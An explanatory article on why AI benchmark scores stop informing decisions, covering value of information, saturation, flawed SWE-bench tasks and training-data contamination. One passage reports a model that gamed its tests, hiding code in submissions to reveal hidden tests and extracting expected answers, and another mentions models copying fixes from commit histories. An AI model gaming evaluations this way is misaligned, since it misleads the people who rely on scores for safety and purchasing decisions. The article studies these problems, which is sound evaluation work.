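# How AI Evaluations Stop Informing Decisions Before Their Scores Reach the Ceiling

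## How an evaluation informs a decision

An AI evaluation runs an AI system on a set of tasks and scores the results. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or simulated attacks on a computer network, and the score may be the share of correct answers or a grade from a human expert. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Customers run them when they choose a product, and legislators have begun to write them into law. These people usually have a decision to make that depends on how a system will perform in use, which no test measures directly.

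An evaluation can stop helping with such a decision while its scores still have plenty of room to rise. This differs from saturation, where a test no longer separates the best systems, usually because their scores are all close to the maximum. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists saturation as one of seven grounds for retiring a benchmark.

### Tasks, scores and constructs

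A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed, shared set of tasks, so different groups can test different systems on it and compare the results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent the phenomenon of interest. The paper's example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The task is to answer the problems in a few words, the metric counts answers that exactly match the key, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning".

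Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score it gives. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, and nobody observes it directly in a model. Testers observe only how many of the model's answers match the key, and someone has to defend any claim beyond that.

The same score can support one claim well and another poorly. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions from this result. The first, that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, is fairly easy to defend because olympiad problems often require techniques of that level. The second is that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, and the 15 correct answers are only weak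 support for it. Validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a reading of a score for a given use, is therefore a property of the claim. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes the same position, following the testing theorist Messick, who held that one validates the inferences drawn from a test rather than the test itself. Nobody can say whether GSM8K is a good benchmark without knowing its intended use.

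### Three kinds of decision

People use scores to choose between models. In January 2026 Apple confirmed that Google's Gemini would power the models behind its assistant Siri. In a statement included in BGR's *Apple Confirms Next-Gen Siri Will Be Powered By Google's Gemini*, Apple said it had chosen Google's technology "after careful evaluation", but it named no tests. A buyer in Apple's position mostly needs to rank the candidates on its own kind of work, and public benchmarks may not cover that work at all. The software company Salesforce, according to Fortune (2025), wrote an internal benchmark for tasks that its customers' sales and service staff do, such as finding prospects and summarising support cases.

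People also use scores to decide when to apply safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said in advance that it will act. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer works out how a system could do serious harm, designs proxy tasks for the harmful ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model can, the developer takes some action, such as withholding release. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. That classification brings considerably heavier obligations.

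A threshold decision can go wrong in either direction. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) notes that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a dangerous release, while an overly strict one holds back a useful model and may lose credibility that it will need when the danger is real. The paper advises evaluators to name the decision before they design anything, and to agree on the threshold at that stage, because arguing about it is much worse once the result is known.

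The remaining use is tracking whether systems are getting better at something, and how fast. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder. The paper compares the MMLU scores of 66 models from before November 2023 with the MMLU-Pro scores of 72 models from after June 2024. The newer group scored markedly higher despite the harder exam. This may well be progress, but the paper holds that total scores alone cannot distinguish a real gain in ability from saturation or from contamination, which is the exposure of a model in training to test items, their answers or close variants of them.

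For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy, all of whom used benchmarks to compare models. For the researchers, a better score was often enough; one said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark will not get published. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough in absolute terms, and they mostly thought benchmarks could not settle that. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A low score could end a project, but a high one was not enough to justify a release. The sample was small and recruited partly through professional networks and referrals, so the study cannot establish how common these attitudes are, but it does show that the same score can be sufficient for one group and nearly irrelevant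 to another.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo explains why both attitudes can be right. His main evidence is a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. The old scores were therefore reliable for choosing between those models, but not for checking whether a model met a minimum accuracy, because they overstated every model's accuracy. Rankings can also change, and Koyejo lists several causes, including developers training toward a test to different degrees. He adds that mistakes in the two uses harm different people. A team that misreads a score during development loses some of its own time, whereas an unready system that clears a release threshold harms people who had no say in the measurement.

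### Decision relevance as value of information

Decision relevance is how much a result can improve a particular decision, compared with deciding without it. Decision theory already has a measure for this, the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally, where expected loss is the cost of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The paper applies the definition to AI advice that a person receives, but it works equally well for a test result. In symbols, with $a$ for the action, $\theta$ for the true state of affairs, $s$ for the test result and $L$ for the loss:

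$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]$$

The term before the minus sign is the loss from the best action one can choose without the test. The term after it is the average loss when one sees the result and then picks the best action for that result. The difference is never negative, since a decision-maker who understands the test can always ignore it. The difference is zero when the same action is best for every result.

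The formula assumes that someone can act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one firm's evaluation program, reports that the program produced findings every fortnight for five months, while the live product changed only three times. The paper suggests that repairs were scarcer than information, though it acknowledges that bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same record. Under this definition, even an accurate finding has no value if it does not change any repair.

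### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer must decide whether to put safeguards around a new model before releasing it. Before any test, the probability that the model has a certain dangerous ability, called the prior probability, is 0.3. Safeguards prevent the harm completely but carry a loss of 0.4 whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without them carries a loss of 1, and releasing a safe model without them carries no loss.

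Without a test, adding safeguards brings a certain loss of 0.4, while releasing without them has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the developer releases without them. It would add safeguards only if the probability of danger rose above 0.4, because the expected loss from releasing without them would then be greater than the loss from adding them.

The developer now adds a test that flags any model that completes more than half of the tasks. It flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The probability of a flag is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and the probability of danger after a flag is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, so the developer applies safeguards. Without a flag, the probability of danger is 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05, so the developer releases the model. The expected loss is 0.34 × 0.4 from safeguards plus 0.03 × 1 from releasing dangerous models, for a total of 0.166.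 The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.134, from 0.30 to 0.166. A perfect test would reduce it by 0.18, so this test achieves about three-quarters of the largest possible reduction.

There are at least three ways to break it.

Suppose the test's tasks and solutions have got into the training data. Some safe models now pass the halfway mark from memory, and the share of safe models that the test flags rises from 10% to 60%. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is now 0.27 / 0.69, or 0.39. Because this is just under 0.4, the developer should release without safeguards even after a flag, so no result changes the decision. The test's value falls to zero once the share of safe models it flags passes about 58%.

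Or suppose that the training data are clean but the testers run the model in a weak set-up, with poor tools and too few attempts. Many dangerous models now fail tasks that they could complete in a better set-up, so the test flags only 40% of the dangerous models. A flag is still worth acting on, because a flagged model has a 0.63 probability of being dangerous. But the test misses the other 60% of dangerous models, so the expected loss rises to 0.256 and the value of the test falls from 0.134 to 0.044.

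Finally, suppose the test measures an ability only loosely related to the dangerous one, so that it flags 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. A flag then raises the probability of danger only from 0.30 to 0.35. That is still too low to justify safeguards, so the test's value is again zero.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Probability of danger after a flag | Probability of danger with no flag | Expected loss | Value of the test |
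|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | – | 0.300 | – |
| Working as intended | 90% | 10% | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.134 |
| Contaminated | 90% | 60% | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Weak set-up | 40% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.256 | 0.044 |
| Loosely related ability | 50% | 40% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.300 | 0 |

All the scores in this example are well below the ceiling. The threshold for a flag is half the tasks, and the contaminated models might complete 55% of them. A chart of the scores would look much the same whether the test was worth 0.134 or nothing.

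The table also makes the broken tests look better than they can be in practice, because it assumes the developer knows they are broken. A developer who still believes the original 90% and 10% figures will keep applying safeguards after every flag. Its expected loss is then 0.306 with the contaminated test and 0.322 with the loosely related one, both worse than having no test. With the weak set-up, the mistaken developer takes the same actions as a well-informed one, so its loss does not change, but it thinks an unflagged model has about a 5% chance of being dangerous when the true figure is 22%.

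A test's value also depends on the decision it informs. If safeguards cost 0.2 instead of 0.4, the sensible default is to guard every model, and the test is useful when it doesn't flag a model, because the developer can then skip the safeguards. Even the contaminated test can justify skipping them, since an unflagged model has only a 10% chance of being dangerous. The test is worth 0.032 to this developer, which isn't much, but it was worth nothing to the developer whose safeguards cost 0.4.

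A test result can therefore be evidence about a model's safety without affecting a decision. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the company APIsec, measures this evidence by how much more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. The measure is in bits, and each bit doubles or halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure to elicit harm carries 3.17 bits in favour of safety. If it succeeds against 90% of both, the same failure carries none, so a high success rate alone does not show that a procedure is useful. An unflagged result from the contaminated test still carries 2 bits, but they are worthless to the developer with the costlier safeguards, which was going to release the model anyway.

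### Three inferences behind every use of a score

Anyone who bases a decision on a score relies on three inferences: that the score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, that the decision depends on that ability, and that the tested system is the one in use. Each of the three failures in the example invalidates a different one of these inferences.

A score reflects an ability when the system got the score by using that ability. Contamination makes this inference unreliable, because a model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Search-time contamination, in which a model uses its tools to find test items or answers during the test, has the same effect. Scores can also differ by chance. In their review of 445 benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so some published differences between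 models may be noise. The problem is severe for rare events. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that does harm once in a thousand prompts from one that does so half as often. If the model does no harm on the test, the odds that it is the worse of the two fall only to 0.77 times their previous value.

Whether a test measures the ability at stake depends on the decision as much as on the test. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a safety case must assume that a model that fails the proxy task is also unable to do the dangerous thing. The assumption fails if there is another route to the same harm that the evaluators did not think of. They consider it defensible for misuse by people, given enough expertise among the evaluators, and much harder to defend for systems that act on their own. A similar problem arises in more ordinary uses, such as medicine, where one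 researcher interviewed by Hardy and colleagues had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over well to clinical settings. Test makers often leave this inference unsupported. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Even when a test initially measures the ability a decision depends on, a gap between the two can grow as uses change, which is called construct drift.

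People speak of testing "a model", so it is easy to overlook the inference that the tested system is the one in use. Testers run a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, and with some allowance of computing power. Users may have a better or worse scaffold, or a larger or smaller allowance. System mismatch is any such difference between the tested system and the one in use. It includes the weak set-up in the example, and it overlaps with failures of what Barnett and Thiergart call adequate capability elicitation, the assumption that evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. When that assumption fails, evaluators conclude that a system cannot do something that it can.

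Changing a test to support one of these inferences can weaken another. Gekker and colleagues describe a test of whether a model can discover software vulnerabilities, in which the model receives a flawed program and must exploit the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. If the task was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. Even if the evaluators keep it out, the model may find a description of the flaw online, and the test then measures how well it exploits flaws that other people have discovered. If the evaluators cut off internet access, the score reflects the ability to discover flaws. But real attackers have the internet, so the system under test no longer resembles the one that worries the decision-maker. Which of these imperfect tests to run depends on the decision, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks test makers to state how the score should be interpreted,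 the test protocol, and the decision it should inform before anyone treats a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

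## Saturation, and scores limited by flawed test items

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation precisely and apply the definition to 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated when the top scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model scores well above the rest. In slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

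The definition does not depend on human performance. Models that all outscore human test-takers may still differ from one another, in which case the test can still rank them.

### The saturation index

The paper compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone could produce. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ for the two scores, written as fractions, and $n$ for the number of test items:

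$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}\qquad\qquad S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this error, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high saturation and 0.9 and above as very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. This 1-point gap is about 0.3 of its standard error of 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92.

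The formula uses $\sqrt{n}$ where a textbook version would use $n$, because the paper's benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With $n$, the largest would look unsaturated merely because of their size. The square root treats the 500 problems in MATH-500 as if there were about 22. With the full 500, the index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which the paper would class as low. When the paper tested replacing $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

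With that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The textbook formula would lower every index, so using it could lower these counts but not raise them.

Age had a weaker effect than one might expect. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, in a regression that included all the properties, age was one of the two most consistent predictors, along with the number of test items. More than two in five of the newer benchmarks have already lost most of their power to separate the leading models, so choosing a new benchmark does not guarantee a useful one.

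Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable benefit. The comparison also measured how closely models' scores cluster, whereas people mostly keep test sets private to stop models from learning the answers. If five models score 95% on a private test without having learned the answers beforehand, the test is saturated, but its scores still reflect how well the models can answer such questions.

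### Clustering at middling scores

The index measures only how closely the top models' scores cluster. Because the true ceiling of most benchmarks is unknown, the paper uses the best observed score instead. The index can therefore be high anywhere on the scale. LiveBench, which its makers regularly refresh to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 when its top models scored about 79% and the five best were within 1.09 points of one another. Even the textbook formula gives LiveBench an index of about 0.70.

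Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnated because a better model might still score clearly above the others. Someone tracking progress can therefore keep running the test and wait for such a model. But a buyer choosing among those five models today can learn almost nothing from the test, even though scores could still rise by 21 points.

A test can also inform some buyers' decisions but not others'. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 programming tasks written by working engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The next model scored 46.5%. These scores can't settle a choice between the top two models, but they are quite informative for anyone considering the third.

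Saturation may even be good news for a decision about absolute ability. Five models at 98% on a valid mathematics test can all do that kind of mathematics, and Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be a sign of real mastery. This reading assumes that the test items are sound. Some items have wrong answer keys, or tests that reject correct work, and a system working honestly will lose marks on them however able it is. The effective ceiling is the highest score that honest work can reach given these flawed items. It can lie well below 100%, in which case scores may bunch together at a level that seems to leave room for improvement.

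### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs released in 2023, is the best-documented case. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code repository as it stood before anyone resolved the issue, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

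The grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests that failed on the old code check whether the patch fixes the problem, and tests that already passed check whether it broke something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The human fix that the project accepted is called the gold patch. The grader never compares the model's patch with it, but most of the trouble with SWE-bench arises because the project's developers wrote the hidden tests to check that fix. They had no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solved the same problem another way.

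OpenAI knew that the original tasks had such flaws, so it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers then reported scores on it with most major releases. The benchmark also had a role in safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

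### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

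In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation that was not specified in the issue. One task, from the Python code checker Pylint, was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to create as part of their fix, but this name does not appear in the issue. A model can make the tool read type hints correctly and still fail, because the tests stop with an error when they can't find the function.

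Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for things nobody had asked for. In a task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the issue describes a function that misses one root of a certain kind of equation. The developers fixed that fault and two others at the same time, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault described in the issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven flawed tasks had various other problems.

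If honest work cannot pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, and can pass all the others, the effective ceiling is

$$\frac{500-82}{500}=83.6\%$$

or about 84%. The best score of the time was less than three points below it. Anyone who looked at the 80.9% and assumed a ceiling of 100% would have seen 19 points of room.

The estimate also affects whether the benchmark counts as saturated. Besides the 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%, and the index for these three scores is above 0.99. The benchmark had stagnated if the ceiling is 100% and was saturated if it is 84%, but no one could tell which from the scores alone.

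### Scores above the ceiling

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card (a report on testing and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June, according to figures R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic's system cards. The saturation index for the three scores in the Mythos Preview card (93.9%, 80.8% and 80.6%) is only 0.16. By this index, the benchmark was no longer saturated two months after OpenAI stopped using it.

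The audit makes that recovery hard to accept at face value. A score of 93.9% is about 470 tasks, and only 418 are sound by OpenAI's count. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed at least 52 or so of the 82 flawed tasks, and more if it failed any of the sound ones. For Mythos 5 the minimum is about 60. In general, if a model passes a share $h$ of the sound tasks and a share $g$ of the flawed ones, its score is

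$$0.836\,h+0.164\,g$$

and no score above 83.6% is possible unless $g$ is greater than zero.

A model may pass a flawed task because it remembers the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that leading models sometimes do, although Anthropic concluded from its own checks that memory did not explain the gain. A model may also guess well. The Pylint tests import `get_annotation` together with another function, `get_visibility`, so a programmer who followed the project's habits might well choose the right name. Guessing this way is a useful skill on a team, but it isn't part of the task described in the issue. Finally, the audit may have been too harsh. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still solve some of them legitimately.

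The total score is the same under either explanation. A buyer would want to know if Mythos Preview guesses conventions better than earlier models, but extra points that come from memorized fixes will not carry over to the buyer's own code.

A model that scores just below the ceiling may still have more sound tasks left to solve than its score suggests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. Suppose that a model scoring 80.9% had passed 31 of the flawed tasks. It would then have solved about 374 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%, leaving more room for real improvement than the three-point gap between its score and the ceiling suggests. The six-month gain from 74.9% to 80.9% equals 30 tasks, one fewer than those 31. This comparison shows how little of the test was left to measure progress, though it doesn't prove that the gain came from flawed tasks.

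The 84% figure is uncertain. OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for one of its models, and engineers had to judge when an unstated requirement was unreasonable. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If Epoch's estimate is right, Mythos Preview's score could be entirely legitimate. One of SWE-bench's creators, who posts on Hacker News as ofirpress, called the benchmark saturated at 93.9%, and Mythos 5 later scored higher.

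Uncertainty about the ceiling matters most when someone converts scores into another measure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* did this using the time each task had taken human programmers. By this method, the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% implied that the length of task a model could complete half the time had grown from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the results "could really be anything".

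Flawed test items can also keep a safety threshold from being triggered, and this failure is harder to notice. A developer might promise extra safeguards once a model scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified. If the effective ceiling is 84%, a model could have all the ability that worries the developer and still not reach the threshold unless it also passed flawed tasks, by memory or by a good guess. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A threshold set on the 418 sound tasks would at least be reachable without passing flawed ones.

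### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues had introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (September 2025). Its 1,865 problems come from 41 repositories, and some would take a professional hours or days to solve. The paper reports that people verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the added context includes a list of requirements, an obvious remedy for hidden demands like the one in the Pylint task. The best model at launch, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

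OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it and did not name a successor. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated each one inside its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

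Some of the flaws were very small. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Some of the broken tasks don't lower the effective ceiling. Their tests have low coverage, which means they check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. These tasks push scores up and don't stop a correct fix from passing. Subtracting every broken task therefore gives a ceiling that is too low, at 72.6% in the agent-assisted review and 65.9% in the engineers' review. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in the low-coverage category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. If all of these tasks were counted as broken, removing them leaves 170 tasks in the agent-assisted review and 180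 in the engineers' review that may reject correct work. The two reviews then agree closely on the ceiling, and most of their disagreement is about tests that are too easy to pass.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Broken tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, low-coverage tests | no such category | 30 | 69 |
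| Tasks that may reject correct work | 82 | 170 | 180 |
| Effective ceiling | 83.6% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best score by June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The best score is above the ceiling here too, by about 26 tasks on one count and 36 on the other. The excess is smaller than on SWE-bench Verified, and the same explanations could apply.

Low coverage makes even a plausible score hard to interpret, because errors from lax tests partly cancel out errors from overly strict ones. If a model loses 20 tasks to overly strict tests and gains 20 from lax ones, its score will be right by accident. SWE-bench Verified may have lax tests as well. OpenAI's audit of it concentrated on tasks that models failed, so it was poorly suited to finding wrong fixes that pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed patches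 that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a patch even if the fix is correct, so these rejections don't show how many tests are lax, but they do suggest that passing the benchmark is easier than getting a patch accepted by the project.

These faults affected people who were choosing products. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. A buyer using the index to choose between them would have got a different answer in May than in July, though neither product had changed.

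### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, but a shortage of hard tasks and a dispute over scoring spoiled the measurement. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

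GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

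METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them instead raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest for the same model.

There is a case for each rule. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model can do it, so counting the attempt as a success seems too generous, and counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Discarding the attempt avoids both errors but loses data, and METR had few long tasks to begin with. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no data on several of the most informative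 long tasks. The curve therefore crosses 50% where there are almost no observations, which is why the interval is so wide.

How GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models also depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview earlier received a horizon of at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be behind it if scored at 11.3 hours and far ahead if scored at 270 hours.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, which would bring the model to the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR concluded that it could not, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that it was not far beyond other leading models.

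## Test answers in the training data

Contamination is a model's exposure to test material during training. It raises the model's score above what its ability would produce, whereas flawed test items lower scores by marking correct work wrong. Developers rarely intend it. They train models on huge collections of text and code from the web, where most public benchmarks and their source material can also be found.

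### How test material reaches a model

In the simplest case, the training data include an exact copy of a test item and its answer. Each published SWE-bench task includes its gold patch (the reference fix), so anyone who collects public files in bulk may collect the answers too. A model trained on these files can memorize the fix and reproduce it when given the issue text.

Benchmark questions can also enter the training data in reworded form, because people discuss them in forums, translate them and write similar practice questions. A model can then learn the answers even if the original wording is absent, and a filter that searches for that wording will miss the reworded versions.

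Test items taken from public sources pose a further problem, because the sources were public before the benchmark existed. According to *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), model developers usually collect a recent snapshot of each code repository to keep their training data current, and that snapshot normally still contains the fixes for old bugs. A model can therefore train on the repaired code without training on any page that mentions SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code from 2023, and found all 12 of the SWE-bench Verified repositories and 78.9% of the benchmark's patches.

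Release notes in the training data can also reveal test answers. OpenAI gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI presents the task as an example of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. The model's knowledge of later versions supplied the missing requirement. Such knowledge would not help a programmer fix a bug today, because the release notes for that fix have not been written yet.

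The mildest form is familiarity with a repository. A model that has trained on Django's code many times may know which folder holds the code for database fields and go straight there, even if it never saw the fix. Calling this contamination stretches the definition, since knowing Django is a real skill for working on Django. But the score overstates how well the model would do on code it has never seen, such as a company's private code.

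A simple formula shows how memory raises a score. Let $h$ be the share of items that a model would solve without memory, and $r$ the share of the remaining items on which it remembers enough to pass. Its score is

$$s = h + (1-h)\,r$$

If a model remembers the answers to a fraction $r = 0.2$ of the items it would otherwise fail, a score of 30% without memory becomes 44%, and a score of 80% becomes 84%. The stronger model gains less because it has fewer failed items to correct, so its small gain doesn't show that it remembers few answers.

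Training on a task's answer does not guarantee a pass either. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading submissions failed, although the fixes were probably in the models' training data. The most common reason, in 16 of the 30, was that the model looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Looking for copies in the data

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Only someone with access to the data can do this, and the developers of closed models do not publish theirs. The search also misses paraphrases. Searching for shorter runs catches more of them, but it also matches ordinary phrases that have nothing to do with the test. A search for the text of a SWE-bench issue will also miss the repaired code, which appears in the repository without the issue text.

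Some test makers add a canary string, a long random identifier, to every file of a benchmark. Developers can then remove any file that contains it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on such a file. Both uses fail when someone copies the questions without the string, or when the training data includes the repositories the questions came from, which never contained it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary string and password protection for published test files, which would at least reduce the number of stray copies.

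Likelihood tests check for contamination using the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. The model should on average give the actual next word a higher probability in text from its training data than in new text. Wu and colleagues tried four such tests on three open models whose training data they could inspect. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen contaminated item above a randomly chosen clean one. The four tests mostly scored about 0.5, the same as random guessing.

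In one Astropy task, the fix changes a single value on one line, from `1` to `right`. The model assigns similarly high probabilities to the broken and repaired lines, so a likelihood test cannot determine which of them was in the training data. Likelihood tests also require access to the model's probabilities, which many closed models do not expose.

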